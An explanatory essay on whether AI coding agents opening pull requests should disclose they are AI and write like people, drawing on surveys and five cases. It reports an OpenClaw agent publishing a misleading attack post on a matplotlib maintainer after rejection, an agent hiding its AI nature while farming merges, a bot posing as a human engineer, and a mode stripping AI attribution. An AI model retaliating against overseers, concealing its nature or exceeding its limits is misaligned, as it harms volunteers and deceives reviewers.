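# Should AI agents that open pull requests disclose what they are, and should they write like people?

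## What does an agent write when it opens a pull request, and what makes the text sound human?

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, sent with a written description for others to review. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depend on pull requests for outside help. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides whether to accept each one. Most of this work happens on GitHub, whose *About pull requests* page describes a pull request as a way to turn code changes into a conversation. Until recently, that conversation was between people, apart from a few simple bots that did chores such as updating an old library.

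An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps by itself, such as writing code, opening a pull request and answering comments. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and for whom it acts. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimated that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of such agents in October 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a later estimate that put adoption at 22 to 29 percent by February 2026.

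Agents write a good deal of English along with their code, and the operator (or the company that built the agent) has two choices to make about that text. The first is disclosure, which is whether a statement or visible label tells readers that an AI system wrote some or all of the text. The second is voice, which is whether the text has features that readers associate with a person, such as "I", small talk or an apology. These choices are separate, though people often confuse them. An agent can disclose that it is an AI and still write conversationally, or hide that fact and write impersonally.

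### One bug fix, from the first edit to the merge

In an invented example, a small charting program crashes when someone opens an empty spreadsheet, and a user reports the crash in an issue, a public note of a problem. An operator hands the issue to an agent, or the agent may start automatically. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a setting that starts Copilot, GitHub's own agent, on a schedule or whenever an issue appears.

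The agent works in a loop, as Robbes and colleagues describe. A language model receives the task and generates a request for a tool, such as a file search. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete. Here the agent finds a function named `read_rows()`, changes it to return an empty list for an empty file, adds a test and runs the whole test suite.

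The account profile is in place before the agent touches the code. GitHub shows a username beside every action and links it to the profile. GitHub intends user accounts for humans but lets people create "machine user" accounts for automated work. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and usually Cursor open them from the developer's account. A maintainer may therefore see either a product's name or a colleague's name on the pull request.

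The agent saves its edit as a commit, a recorded change with a message attached. Agents often write this message without asking the user. The message stays in the project's history, so its most important reader may be a stranger who wonders five years later why `read_rows()` returns an empty list. It may end with a commit trailer, a labelled line such as "Assisted-by" that records who or what took part.

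The agent then gives the pull request a title and a description. The title appears as one line in a list, and a busy maintainer may read nothing else. The description explains what was wrong, what changed and how the agent tested it. Maintainers usually read it before the code and rely on it while they read the code, so a false description misleads their review. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7 percent of pull requests, including some that described changes the agent never made. The mismatched pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge.

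Suppose the maintainer comments beside the changed line, asking whether the program should show a warning instead. Some agents will revise the code, add a second commit and reply. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, Copilot does this when a reviewer mentions it by name, and it also rewrites the title and description as it works through the feedback. GitHub says Copilot ignores comments from anyone without write access to the repository, so the user who reported the crash might get no reply to the same question.

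If nobody answers for a week, an agent may post a reminder or a note that the tests still pass. An agent with the right tools can also write outside the pull request, by sending email or publishing a blog post. In this case the maintainer is satisfied with the second version and merges it, which makes the fix part of the program.

### Whose time the text takes up

Writing all of this takes an agent almost no effort, but reading it takes a maintainer as much as ever. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and build their account on this imbalance, in which code gets easier to produce while reviewers' attention stays scarce. They distinguish correct changes from reviewable ones, because a correct change can still be hard to review if nobody explains the reason for it or is prepared to maintain it. They also cite an analysis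 of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

In the repositories studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the average share of submitted pull requests with traceable AI use rose from 10.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8 percent in the second. These figures exclude AI use that left no trace.

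Maintainers call AI-generated contributions of low quality or low value "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found no more than a handful a month before September 2025 and 335 in July 2026. The true number is surely higher, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may also reflect the spread of the phrase.

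### An agent acting alone, and a person who uses AI

A developer could instead have asked an AI assistant in a code editor for the charting fix. According to GitHub's overview of Copilot, the developer would still have to create the branch, write the commit message, open the pull request and write its description. The maintainer would then be reading text that a person wrote and sent under their own name. That person can say whether they hit the bug themselves, and will be around to answer for the fix.

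When an agent acts alone, the maintainer is the first person to read its text. Agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, come close to acting alone. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes how they wake at regular intervals, reread the files that hold their persona and memory, and can edit those files themselves. Some projects' rules distinguish agents acting alone from those a person supervises. The rules for starship, a command-line tool, bar any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop", according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

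Much real work falls between these two. A developer may start Claude Code, glance at the result and let it open the pull request under the developer's name. Pull requests that agents opened under developers' own accounts drew 53 percent of the 92,042 review comments in Farrag's main sample. The maintainer can't tell how closely anyone checked the result. Researchers have similar trouble. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents from their habits, points out that a widely used dataset can identify Claude Code's pull requests only by the lines that the tool adds about itself. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) checked the pull requests that the same dataset labels as human and removed 1,044 that came from automated agents.

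Reviewers have to guess who or what is behind a pull request. Rahman and colleagues list the cues available to reviewers: any disclosure, the description, the tests, the commit history, and the replies. Much of this is text, so an agent's writing style serves as evidence, whether or not its operator intended it to.

### Five features of a human voice

"Sounds human" is too broad a description to be useful, because it covers features that an operator can turn on or off separately. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wording of 395 outputs that people had described as humanlike or harmful into 19 types, including expressions of emotion, intention and embodiment. Five features are enough for pull requests. The example lines below are invented.

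| Feature | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Readable prose | "The program crashed because it expected at least one row." | "Cause: zero rows." |
| First person | "I added a test." | "Added a test." |
| Feelings and courtesies | "Sorry, the first version missed this. Thanks for the catch!" | "The first version missed this." |
| Claims of experience | "Ran into this at work last month." | "Reproduced with an empty file." |
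| Human persona | An account named Maria K., with a portrait, that answers after lunch | An account named chart-fix-bot that answers at once |

Readable prose raises the least concern of the five. A clear explanation of a crash doesn't imply that a person wrote it, and DeVrio and colleagues caution that no wording is perfectly free of human associations, because all language is fundamentally human. Agents also vary in how much prose they use. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, a study of 33,596 pull requests, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI Codex favoured headings and lists while Cursor mostly wrote plain paragraphs.

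The first person is the humanlike feature that people notice, and it is also by far the most common. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, counted 1,233 humanlike markers in Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 30 programming tasks, and 735 of them were first-person words. But how often a marker appears is a poor guide to its effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which changing "the system" to "I" did not make people see the system as more humanlike overall. This result may not carry over to maintainers, but it is a good reason not to treat "I" as the whole problem.

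Expressions of feeling and courtesy range from conventions that mean almost nothing ("thanks") to reports of an inner state ("I was mortified"). Watanabe and colleagues searched pull request descriptions for 15 polite phrases, such as "happy to" and "let me know", and Cursor stood out for using them. A maintainer who reads "sorry" may feel some pull to reply gently, which takes a little effort even when no person is there to receive the reply.

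Claims of experience are different because they can be plainly false. DeVrio and colleagues recorded an example in which Meta AI offered an air conditioner "that I never ended up using". In a pull request, such a claim also matters because maintainers may reject a change as speculative. Raskin and colleagues found 46 pull requests rejected for this reason, which either fixed faults that never occur in practice or added features that nobody had discussed. "Ran into this at work" is useful evidence that a real user hit the fault, but not if an agent made it up. If the agent ran the test, it can write "Reproduced with an empty file" instead, which gives its true grounds.

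A human persona is a name, picture, biography or pattern of behaviour that presents an account as a person. Most of it sits outside the message, so an operator could remove every "I" and "sorry" from the text and still leave Maria K.'s portrait beside it. Timing is also part of the persona. A thoughtful reply within four seconds reveals that the account is automated, and an operator can hide this by adding a delay or keeping the agent quiet at night. Projects watch for such patterns. One automated check that Raskin and colleagues describe flags new accounts that copy an unusually high number of repositories within 24 hours.

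Miller wrote seven short rules for the model, each against one habit, such as first-person words, displays of feeling or greetings. With the rules in place, the markers fell from 1,233 to 33, so an operator can easily change an agent's voice with a paragraph of instructions. But Miller applied all seven rules together, so the effect of each one by itself is unknown, and did not test whether the answers stayed as good. The rules also don't cover personas, which depend mostly on how someone sets up the account.

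### Disclosure and voice in one grid

Together, the two choices give four ways to send the charting fix. Mechanical output is the opposite extreme from a full human voice. It states facts about a change in a fixed, impersonal form, with no "I" and no social phrases.

| | Human voice | Mechanical output |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | "I'm an AI agent working for Dana Reyes. Sorry about the first version! I think this one handles empty files." | "Author: AI agent. Operator: Dana Reyes. Change: `read_rows()` returns an empty list for an empty file. Tests: 214 passed." |
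| **Undisclosed** | "Hi! I ran into this at work and thought I'd send a fix. Hope it helps!" | "Change: `read_rows()` returns an empty list for an empty file. Tests: 214 passed." |

The undisclosed mechanical line contains nothing false, but a maintainer could easily take it for a person's work because plenty of programmers write that way. Removing the human voice therefore doesn't disclose that an agent wrote the text. The grid also leaves out intermediate cases. An agent can disclose itself in a trailer that few people open, and it can keep the first person while dropping the apologies.

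Deciding whether agents should say what they are means choosing between the rows. The title's other question, whether they should write like people, is about the cell where the agent discloses what it is and sounds human. Dana Reyes's agent belongs there because it tells the maintainer what it is and then says it is sorry.

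## What has happened when agents wrote to maintainers as people do?

Dana Reyes and the charting fix are invented, but real software has written to maintainers as a person would. Five cases between 2018 and July 2026 are documented well enough to examine. The sample is skewed because each case came to light when somebody complained, leaked something or announced it. An agent that passed for a person without annoying anyone would have left no record.

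### Luc Esape, 2018

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden and Inria in France built Repairnator, a bot that repaired programs, years before language models could do so. It watched open-source projects on GitHub for failed builds. A build automatically compiles and tests a project after each change, and it fails if any test fails. Repairnator reproduced the failure, ran several experimental repair programs and kept any edit that made the tests pass. A team member then quickly checked the patch and sent it to the project as a pull request.

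The name on those pull requests was Luc Esape. In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018), Monperrus, Urli and colleagues describe creating the account and presenting Luc as a software engineer in their lab. Luc had a profile picture and looked like "a junior developer, eager to make open-source contributions".

They did this because they wanted the experiment to show that a bot could compete with human programmers. They required that each patch arrive before a human fix and that a developer merge it permanently. They wrote that earlier research had found people less willing to accept contributions from bots than identical ones from humans. A developer who knew about the bot might hold its patches to a higher standard, and the experiment would then measure prejudice along with quality. The study they cite looked at question-and-answer websites, so applying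 it to code review was a reasonable guess.

In 2017 Repairnator found 15 patches in 3,551 attempts, but all of them came too late or worked only by coincidence. In the first half of 2018, developers merged five of its patches. One of these fixed a build that failed on 12 January at about half past twelve. Repairnator noticed the failure at 1:08 pm and had a patch ten minutes later. A team member approved the pull request at 1:35, and the developer merged it at 2:10 with the words "Thanks for the patch!" Four of the five developers thanked Luc, the name Repairnator used, in some form.

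The developers learned Luc's real identity from the researchers, who later posted it on every pull request "for sake of ethics". Help Net Security's *Repairnator bot finds software bugs, successfully submits patches* (2018) confirms that the developers had not known at first. The institutions involved seem to have enjoyed the story. STAMP, a research project that Monperrus also worked on, celebrated the press coverage as international recognition in *Luc Esape, artificial software fixer, unmasked by The Register*. KTH wrote in *Intelligent bot Repairnator joins Eclipse* (2019) that the bot had "fooled the Github community".

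Luc counts as an undisclosed agent with a human voice, mostly because of the persona. The harm was small, since a person had looked at each patch first. But the researchers disguised Luc because they thought reviewers would forgive more if they believed a human peer wrote the code. If they were right, Luc received leniency that the reviewers had meant for a junior colleague.

In May 2018, Repairnator sent a patch to Eclipse Ditto, a project that accepts code only from people who have signed a contributor licence agreement, a legal document about the rights to what they contribute. A developer pointed this out to Luc, the software engineer Repairnator was posing as. Monperrus and colleagues write that they were puzzled, because a bot can't sign an agreement and probably isn't entitled to. The developer later thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process", but Monperrus and colleagues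 don't explain who signed the agreement.

### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers had already adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code. Then an account called crabby-rathbun, which signed itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers at the time, recounts the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three later posts.

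Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and written it up as a "good first issue", a task that a project leaves open so that newcomers can learn on it. He says the write-up took him longer than the fix would have. MJ Rathbun's version cut the running time of one operation by 36 percent in its own test. Shambaugh closed the pull request, writing "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and adding that the issue was for human contributors.

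About half an hour later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent commented with a link to a blog post and the line "Judge the code, not the coder." The post was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title. The agent had searched his past contributions, found a 25 percent speed improvement that matplotlib had merged, and used it to accuse him of hypocrisy. It also wrote that the pull request had "threatened him" and that his decision was "insecurity, plain and simple". Shambaugh found invented details in the post, presented as fact. The agent then described the episode in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), which had a section headed "Counterattack" and a list of lessons that included "Research is weaponizable".

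MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an AI, but at first a maintainer had to go looking to find this out. Its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and its GitHub profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised as a symbol OpenClaw users display. Other parts of the account suggested a person. It had a human name, and its introduction described "a scientific coding specialist with a relentless drive". A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. After Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent made its identity clear in both posts by complaining that he had rejected the code because an AI had written it. It did so in a very human voice, with wounded pride, sarcasm and an appeal to justice.

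The maintainers replied to the agent in the same thread, at length and politely. Shambaugh offered it "grace", wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct, and said that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban. He later explained that he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that would crawl the page. The agent posted an apology the next day and kept sending pull requests to other projects.

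The agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously and called the whole thing "a kind of social experiment". By the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, they supervised the agent through messages five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it.

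MJ Rathbun's persona file, SOUL.md, contained "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and "Have strong opinions", as well as "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of these lines had appeared. The file mixed rules of style with rules of behaviour. "Swear when it lands" affects only the wording, but "Push back when necessary" tells the agent what to do when a maintainer says no, which on this project meant arguing with a volunteer.

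It is still uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh assembled its GitHub activity and found that it had been active for 59 hours straight, and that the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh, who was himself the target, estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could well have done this unprompted, but that an operator could just as easily have asked for it.

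Disclosure did protect Shambaugh in one respect. He already knew that an AI agent had written the angry 1,100-word post about him, so he did not mistake it for the work of an obsessive stranger who might come to his house. A maintainer who believed that MJ Rathbun was a person would have had good reason to worry about that.

The disclosure did little for everyone else. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Those readers could see that the agent was an AI, since its whole complaint was about prejudice against an AI. He attributed their reaction to the emotional writing and the effort of checking every claim, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Readers also could not have learned from the blog that matplotlib's maintainers later decided the speed gain was too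 fragile and too dependent on the machine to justify merging the change from anyone.

### Kai Gritun, February 2026

Also that week, an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email. "I'm an autonomous AI agent", the agent wrote, and said it could "actually write and ship code, not just chat". The agent claimed at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw and said it was looking for high-impact projects.

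Socket looked into the account behind the email, and Gooding reported in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* that the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of the account's creation, more than seven a day. Maintainers merged several, including changes to Nx, a tool for building software, and to ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking JavaScript code. The GitHub account did not disclose that an AI was running it.

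Kai Gritun therefore fits two rows of the grid. In email it said it was an AI and wrote as "I". On GitHub it had no label and a name that could pass for a person's. Lawson could decide how to handle the email knowing that an AI had sent it, but this didn't help the people reviewing code for Nx, because a disclosure only reaches people who read the page it appears on. The agent disclosed that it was an AI where this was part of the sales pitch, and omitted it where it might have kept its code from being merged. It is not known whether the operator planned this.

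Socket worried about how such a record could be used later. It called the pattern "reputation farming", in which an account collects merged changes until maintainers trust it. Whoever controls the account can then try a supply chain attack, slipping harmful code into a component that many other programs install. Socket's argument doesn't depend on Kai Gritun having sent anything harmful. An agent with a clear label could collect merges in the same way, but maintainers who saw the label would know that an agent had built the record in two weeks, not a person over years of spare time, and could take that into account when deciding how much to trust it.

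Shambaugh had similarly argued, about his own case, that people rely on reputation because they assume it is hard to build and hard to destroy. But in February one agent built a fair reputation with two weeks' work, and another tried to ruin one in an afternoon.

### Claude Code's undercover mode, March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update had included a file meant for internal debugging. The leak exposed what Fortune (2026) called the "harness", the software that surrounds the model and supplies many of its instructions, but not the model itself. AkitaOnRails (2026), a developer's blog, quotes Anthropic as calling the leak "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

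Developers who read Claude Code's source code found a feature called "undercover mode". Anthropic's programmers had explained its purpose in a comment at the top of the file, which survives in a copy posted as *source dump of claude code*. When the mode is on, Claude Code removes all attribution from its work on public projects "to avoid leaking internal model codenames, project names, or other Anthropic-internal information". The mode turns on automatically unless the project is on a list of Anthropic's own repositories, and no setting forces it off. It applied to Anthropic's staff. According to Tenki, a company that sells a code reviewer, customers' versions contain only an empty stub of the function. Those versions still add lines crediting the tool.

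People disagreed about whether the feature hid only internal information or also passed the tool off as a human. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the commenter mzajc argued that the tool "pretends to be a human", specifically in public projects, and quoted its instructions as evidence. They prohibit "any mention that you are an AI", the phrase "Claude Code" and the lines that name a co-author.

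The other reading is that the programmers' comment was true. Anthropic did have codenames to protect. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the software company Kilo, lists Capybara, Fennec and Numbat among those in the leaked files. An employee testing an unreleased model could have revealed one in a careless commit message. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the feature might help Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners.

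The second reading explains why Anthropic built the mode but not why the ban is so wide. The ban covers even "An AI system helped write this change", which contains no codename. A blanket ban may have been easier to get right, since a model allowed to mention some facts about itself and not others will sometimes pick the wrong one. But the harness could have added that fixed sentence to every commit without involving the model. Even if protecting secrets was the whole motive, as it may well have been, maintainers outside Anthropic would still have received AI-written changes with the evidence of AI authorship removed. Anthropic's statement was about how the code got out and didn't explain the motive.

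In the grid, the instructions belong in the undisclosed row, probably nearer the mechanical end. The lines that mzajc quoted remove labels but don't include instructions to make small talk, apologize or tell a story about work last month, so "pretends to be a human" is a little stronger than the quoted text supports. Unlike in the Luc Esape case, the name on the pull request would usually be that of a real employee who could answer for the code. But maintainers would not know how much of the code and description that employee had written or read.

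The leak revealed an instruction and a default setting, but not how often staff used the mode in outside projects or whether any maintainer had asked about AI and received a false answer. It is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the other cases, but stronger evidence of intent than most, because the company wrote the rule down.

### An agent on SourceHut, July 2026

The last case comes from SourceHut, a smaller code-hosting site where maintainers tend to reply in a sentence or less. On 19 July 2026 an agent using the name lechynte described its approach to contributing there in *Contributing to open source when you're not a human*. According to lechynte (2026), scdoc, a program for producing manual pages, had an eight-year-old bug that let it accept malformed text it should have refused. The agent had reproduced the bug against the project's own code and had a patch ready.

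The agent's comment on the bug report began "I'm an autonomous software agent (not a human)," then gave the patch and the reproduction. It ended by inviting the maintainer to reimplement the fix or tell it to stop, and promised not to send reminders. The agent did much the same for a bug in another project, stegano. This is another case of an agent disclosing what it is while writing like a person, with "I" throughout.

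In the same post, the agent admits that its first attempt, on an earlier project, went worse. It had sent a patch without saying it was an agent, and explained only after the maintainer rejected it. The agent wrote that the rejection "stung" because the maintainer felt misled, not because the code was wrong. If that is accurate, this is the clearest example among the five of concealment doing damage by itself. But the agent's account is the only source, and it is weak evidence of what the maintainer felt or whether the rejection stung the agent.

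The more encouraging case, the scdoc report, has the same weakness. When lechynte published the post, the report was still open, and the maintainer had neither accepted nor rejected the fix. The case is an example of polite disclosure, but not yet evidence that maintainers like it.

Whether an agent keeps a promise like "I won't re-ping" depends on its setup. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to create scheduled reminders "for almost everything". If an operator leaves reminders out, the agent won't send them, whether or not it has promised not to. Otherwise, keeping the promise depends on the agent still having it in view a week later. The promise is still useful to a maintainer, who can at least hold somebody to it.

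But the agent doesn't say in the post who that somebody is, or name an operator. It argues that slop comes from agents being "unaccountable and undisclosed", and then addresses only the lack of disclosure.

### What a label would have prevented

MJ Rathbun and lechynte both disclosed that they were AIs, wrote as "I" and arrived with a tested patch. MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer, while lechynte promised to go away. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they show that an operator's choices about disclosure and writing style don't determine how an agent will behave.

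When an agent hid what it was, it did harm by leading people to make decisions based on a false belief. The developers who merged Luc's patches may have reviewed them more gently than a bot's, and the projects that merged Kai Gritun's changes helped build a record they could not judge properly. A plain label on the pull request would have addressed this kind of harm in a way that a change of writing style would not.

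Harm from the voice is much harder to find in these cases. The best candidate is the sympathy that MJ Rathbun's post won from readers who knew an AI had written it. If the agent had published the same research in mechanical form ("Maintainer merged 25 percent speedup. Maintainer closed 36 percent speedup."), fewer people would have felt sorry for the agent or shared the post. The voice made the attack more persuasive, but the post would still have been an attack without it, because it put a misleading comparison on a public page that named Shambaugh.

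The agents' conduct did the most damage. MJ Rathbun took a task reserved for learners, searched a volunteer's history for something to use against him, and published the result as a blog post without anyone checking it. Kai Gritun sent strangers more than a hundred requests for their attention in two weeks. Full disclosure and dry prose would not have prevented any of this. Having an operator read the blog post first, or not letting the agent publish by itself, could have prevented the attack.

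Shambaugh proposed making agents traceable to the people who run them and holding those people liable. This would require more than an "AI" label. MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, but for days Shambaugh had nobody to write to except the agent. In the invented example, Dana Reyes's agent gives the maintainer her name.

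## Why do maintainers want to know, and what do they do when they suspect a machine?

Dana Reyes's name gives the maintainer of the charting program somebody to write to. The words "AI agent" beside it are useful for other reasons, and the best evidence about those reasons comes from a survey of 239 practitioners. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan published the results in two papers in October 2026. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on trust and evidence, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers how reviewers decide whether a pull request deserves their time.

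Seventy-eight percent of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The researchers asked every respondent matching questions about pull requests from people and pull requests mostly generated by AI. The answers are self-reports, so they show how reviewers think they treat AI-written code, which may differ from what they do when they are tired and have a backlog. The sample also mixes open-source volunteers with people who review their colleagues' code at work.

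### How closely to check

Maintainers can't scrutinize every line equally, so when a familiar contributor sends a change, they rely partly on what they know of that person. 78 percent of respondents counted an author's track record among their reasons for trusting a human pull request. An agent has no comparable history with the project. For AI-written changes, 58 percent looked to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32 percent looked to the tool's reputation.

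Sixty-five percent had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, 24 percent had the same and 11 percent had more. Respondents carried that doubt through to the decision to approve:

| Percent of respondents | Pull request from a person | Pull request mostly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7 | 15.5 |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0 | 23.8 |
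| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6 | 29.3 |
| Want a statement of ownership at the outset | 16.3 | 33.9 |
| Want a summary of what the AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7 | 35.6 |

The fall in reliance on tests makes sense, because the agent that wrote the code has often written the tests too. Suppose the charting program should show a warning for an empty spreadsheet, but the agent writes code that shows an empty chart. Its test will check for the same empty chart and pass. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to think about what the program should do.

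Respondents used different kinds of check on AI-written code, but not more of them. They were more likely to run or inspect the tests and to rewrite part of the logic themselves, and much less likely to trust the author's reasoning.

The difference also depended on the type of change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For a refactor, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 52 percent were willing if a person wrote it and 20 percent if an AI did. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8 and 5 percent, because reviewers wanted an explanation whoever wrote it. Knowing that an AI wrote the code seems to matter most where reviewers would otherwise trust the author without an explanation. However, the question about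 AI always came second and asked about additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat these differences as upper limits.

Some maintainers would accept a different label. *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* (2025), a post about contributions to the forum software Discourse, proposes sorting pull requests into prototypes, which only demonstrate an idea, and changes that are ready for review. Maintainers would then know how much work to expect. An "AI" label indicates this only roughly, because an agent can produce a finished fix and a person can submit messy code.

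### Who answers for the change

The table's rows on ownership concern later maintenance. Somebody may have to explain a working change a year later, or repair it when it breaks another part of the program. Respondents cited technical reasons for pausing a review, such as missing tests, about equally often for human and AI-written changes. The exception was unclear ownership, which twice as many respondents cited for AI-written changes as for human-written ones.

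Only 13 percent of respondents put a named maintenance owner among the most useful things to have with an AI-written change, about the same share as for a human-written one. Twice as many chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change". Dana Reyes's agent gives her name, but she has not yet promised to do either. She could add that sentence if it were true.

Projects give the same reason in their rules. Robles and German's *You can contribute if you* (2026) examines 34 projects that allow AI under conditions, and all 34 wanted contributors to understand what they send. CloudNativePG, a database project, goes further and rules that "The AI generated it" is "never" an acceptable answer (reproduced in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, 2026).

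A human name can also hide how the work was done. LWN, a Linux news site, described a Linux kernel patch that a developer had made with a language model. Even the maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised to learn of the model's role. The maintainer knew whom to ask about the patch, but didn't know there was a reason to ask how well the developer understood it.

### Teaching someone who may not be there

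At EuroPython 2026, fifteen maintainers discussed AI tools for more than two hours. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that they kept returning to the loss of human connection, though the organisers had expected complaints about the time that reviewing takes. One maintainer said, "We need to see the human on the other side." Many enjoy helping a stranger turn a rough fix into an accepted one, and this teaching is part of why they keep volunteering.

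Fifteen people at one conference can't represent all maintainers, but they didn't all dislike AI. Some refused to use the tools, while others had adopted them fully.

Mentoring also has a practical purpose. On GitHub's blog, Abigail Cabunoc Mayes calls it a multiplier that projects lose if they stop helping newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, for example, left a task at matplotlib for a beginner even though he could have fixed it faster himself.

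An agent usually learns nothing lasting from such help, because a review comment doesn't retrain the language model. One respondent to the Saskatchewan survey described a partial exception, a team that updates its AI's instruction files whenever a comment leads to a meaningful change in the code. But that team controls its own agent, while a volunteer who explains something to a stranger's agent doesn't know whether anyone will save the lesson.

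De Icaza (2026) maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that 80 percent of its pull requests now involve AI in some way. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, he argues that maintainers who feel they are talking to a chatbot are usually still talking to a person they can coach, so he doesn't see AI help as a reason to stop teaching. Maintainers would have a much better reason to stop if no person were going to read their replies, but they can't learn this from a label that says only "AI".

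Of the 195 survey respondents who gave a substantive answer about communication, 28 percent described becoming more direct or less inclined to teach when an AI had written the code. One reviewer called reviews of AI work "purely transactional" and reserved empathy for people. If that reviewer mistakes a beginner's code for an AI's, the beginner gets the same transactional review.

### What effort used to show

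Contributing to open source once took enough work to deter people who didn't want to make an effort. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how contributors used to join a mailing list, learn a project's customs and format a patch by hand. Doing this work showed that a contributor cared, though it didn't guarantee good code. It also kept out people who might have been good contributors, so removing it has had some benefit.

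Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a newcomer who sent many machine-generated patches about memory management. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. In the past, he says, someone who had written that many pages would have cared enough to defend them. The maintainers had taken the pages as a sign of commitment and spent their time accordingly.

Neil (2026), a maintainer who blogs under that name, describes one such case in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. A contributor with almost no activity since 2018 sent three pull requests, all made with Claude, that correctly fixed spelling and grammar. Neil closed all three without comment, having concluded that they "weren't about our project at all" and served only to make the contributor's profile look better. Neil admits that this may have been unreasonable,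 and it probably was a little, since the typos are presumably still there. But the worry is common. One of the EuroPython maintainers redid minor bot-generated fixes by hand to avoid crediting an agent.

De Icaza takes nearly the opposite view of an incoming pull request. To him each one is "a real pain point caught in the wild", because a user ran into a problem and cared enough to send a fix. Both can be right about their own projects. When a user hits a crash and asks an agent to fix it, the request is evidence that the crash matters. An agent that goes looking for problems may submit an identical patch without that evidence. A maintainer would therefore learn something from a line about how the problem was found, as well as from one about who wrote the code.

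Survey respondents had largely stopped trusting signs of commitment that take little effort. Asked what makes an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible, 82 percent gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback and 81 percent to good evidence of testing, but only 23 percent to an active GitHub profile. Good prose has also lost value. A vague or generic AI-written description was the most common reason for putting off or skipping a review, ahead of failing tests.

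### What maintainers do when they suspect a machine

Some maintainers just ask the contributor. One maintainer at EuroPython told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, and the contributor answered, "Um, I wrote this last night." The maintainer was embarrassed, and the volunteer had learned that they sounded like a machine.

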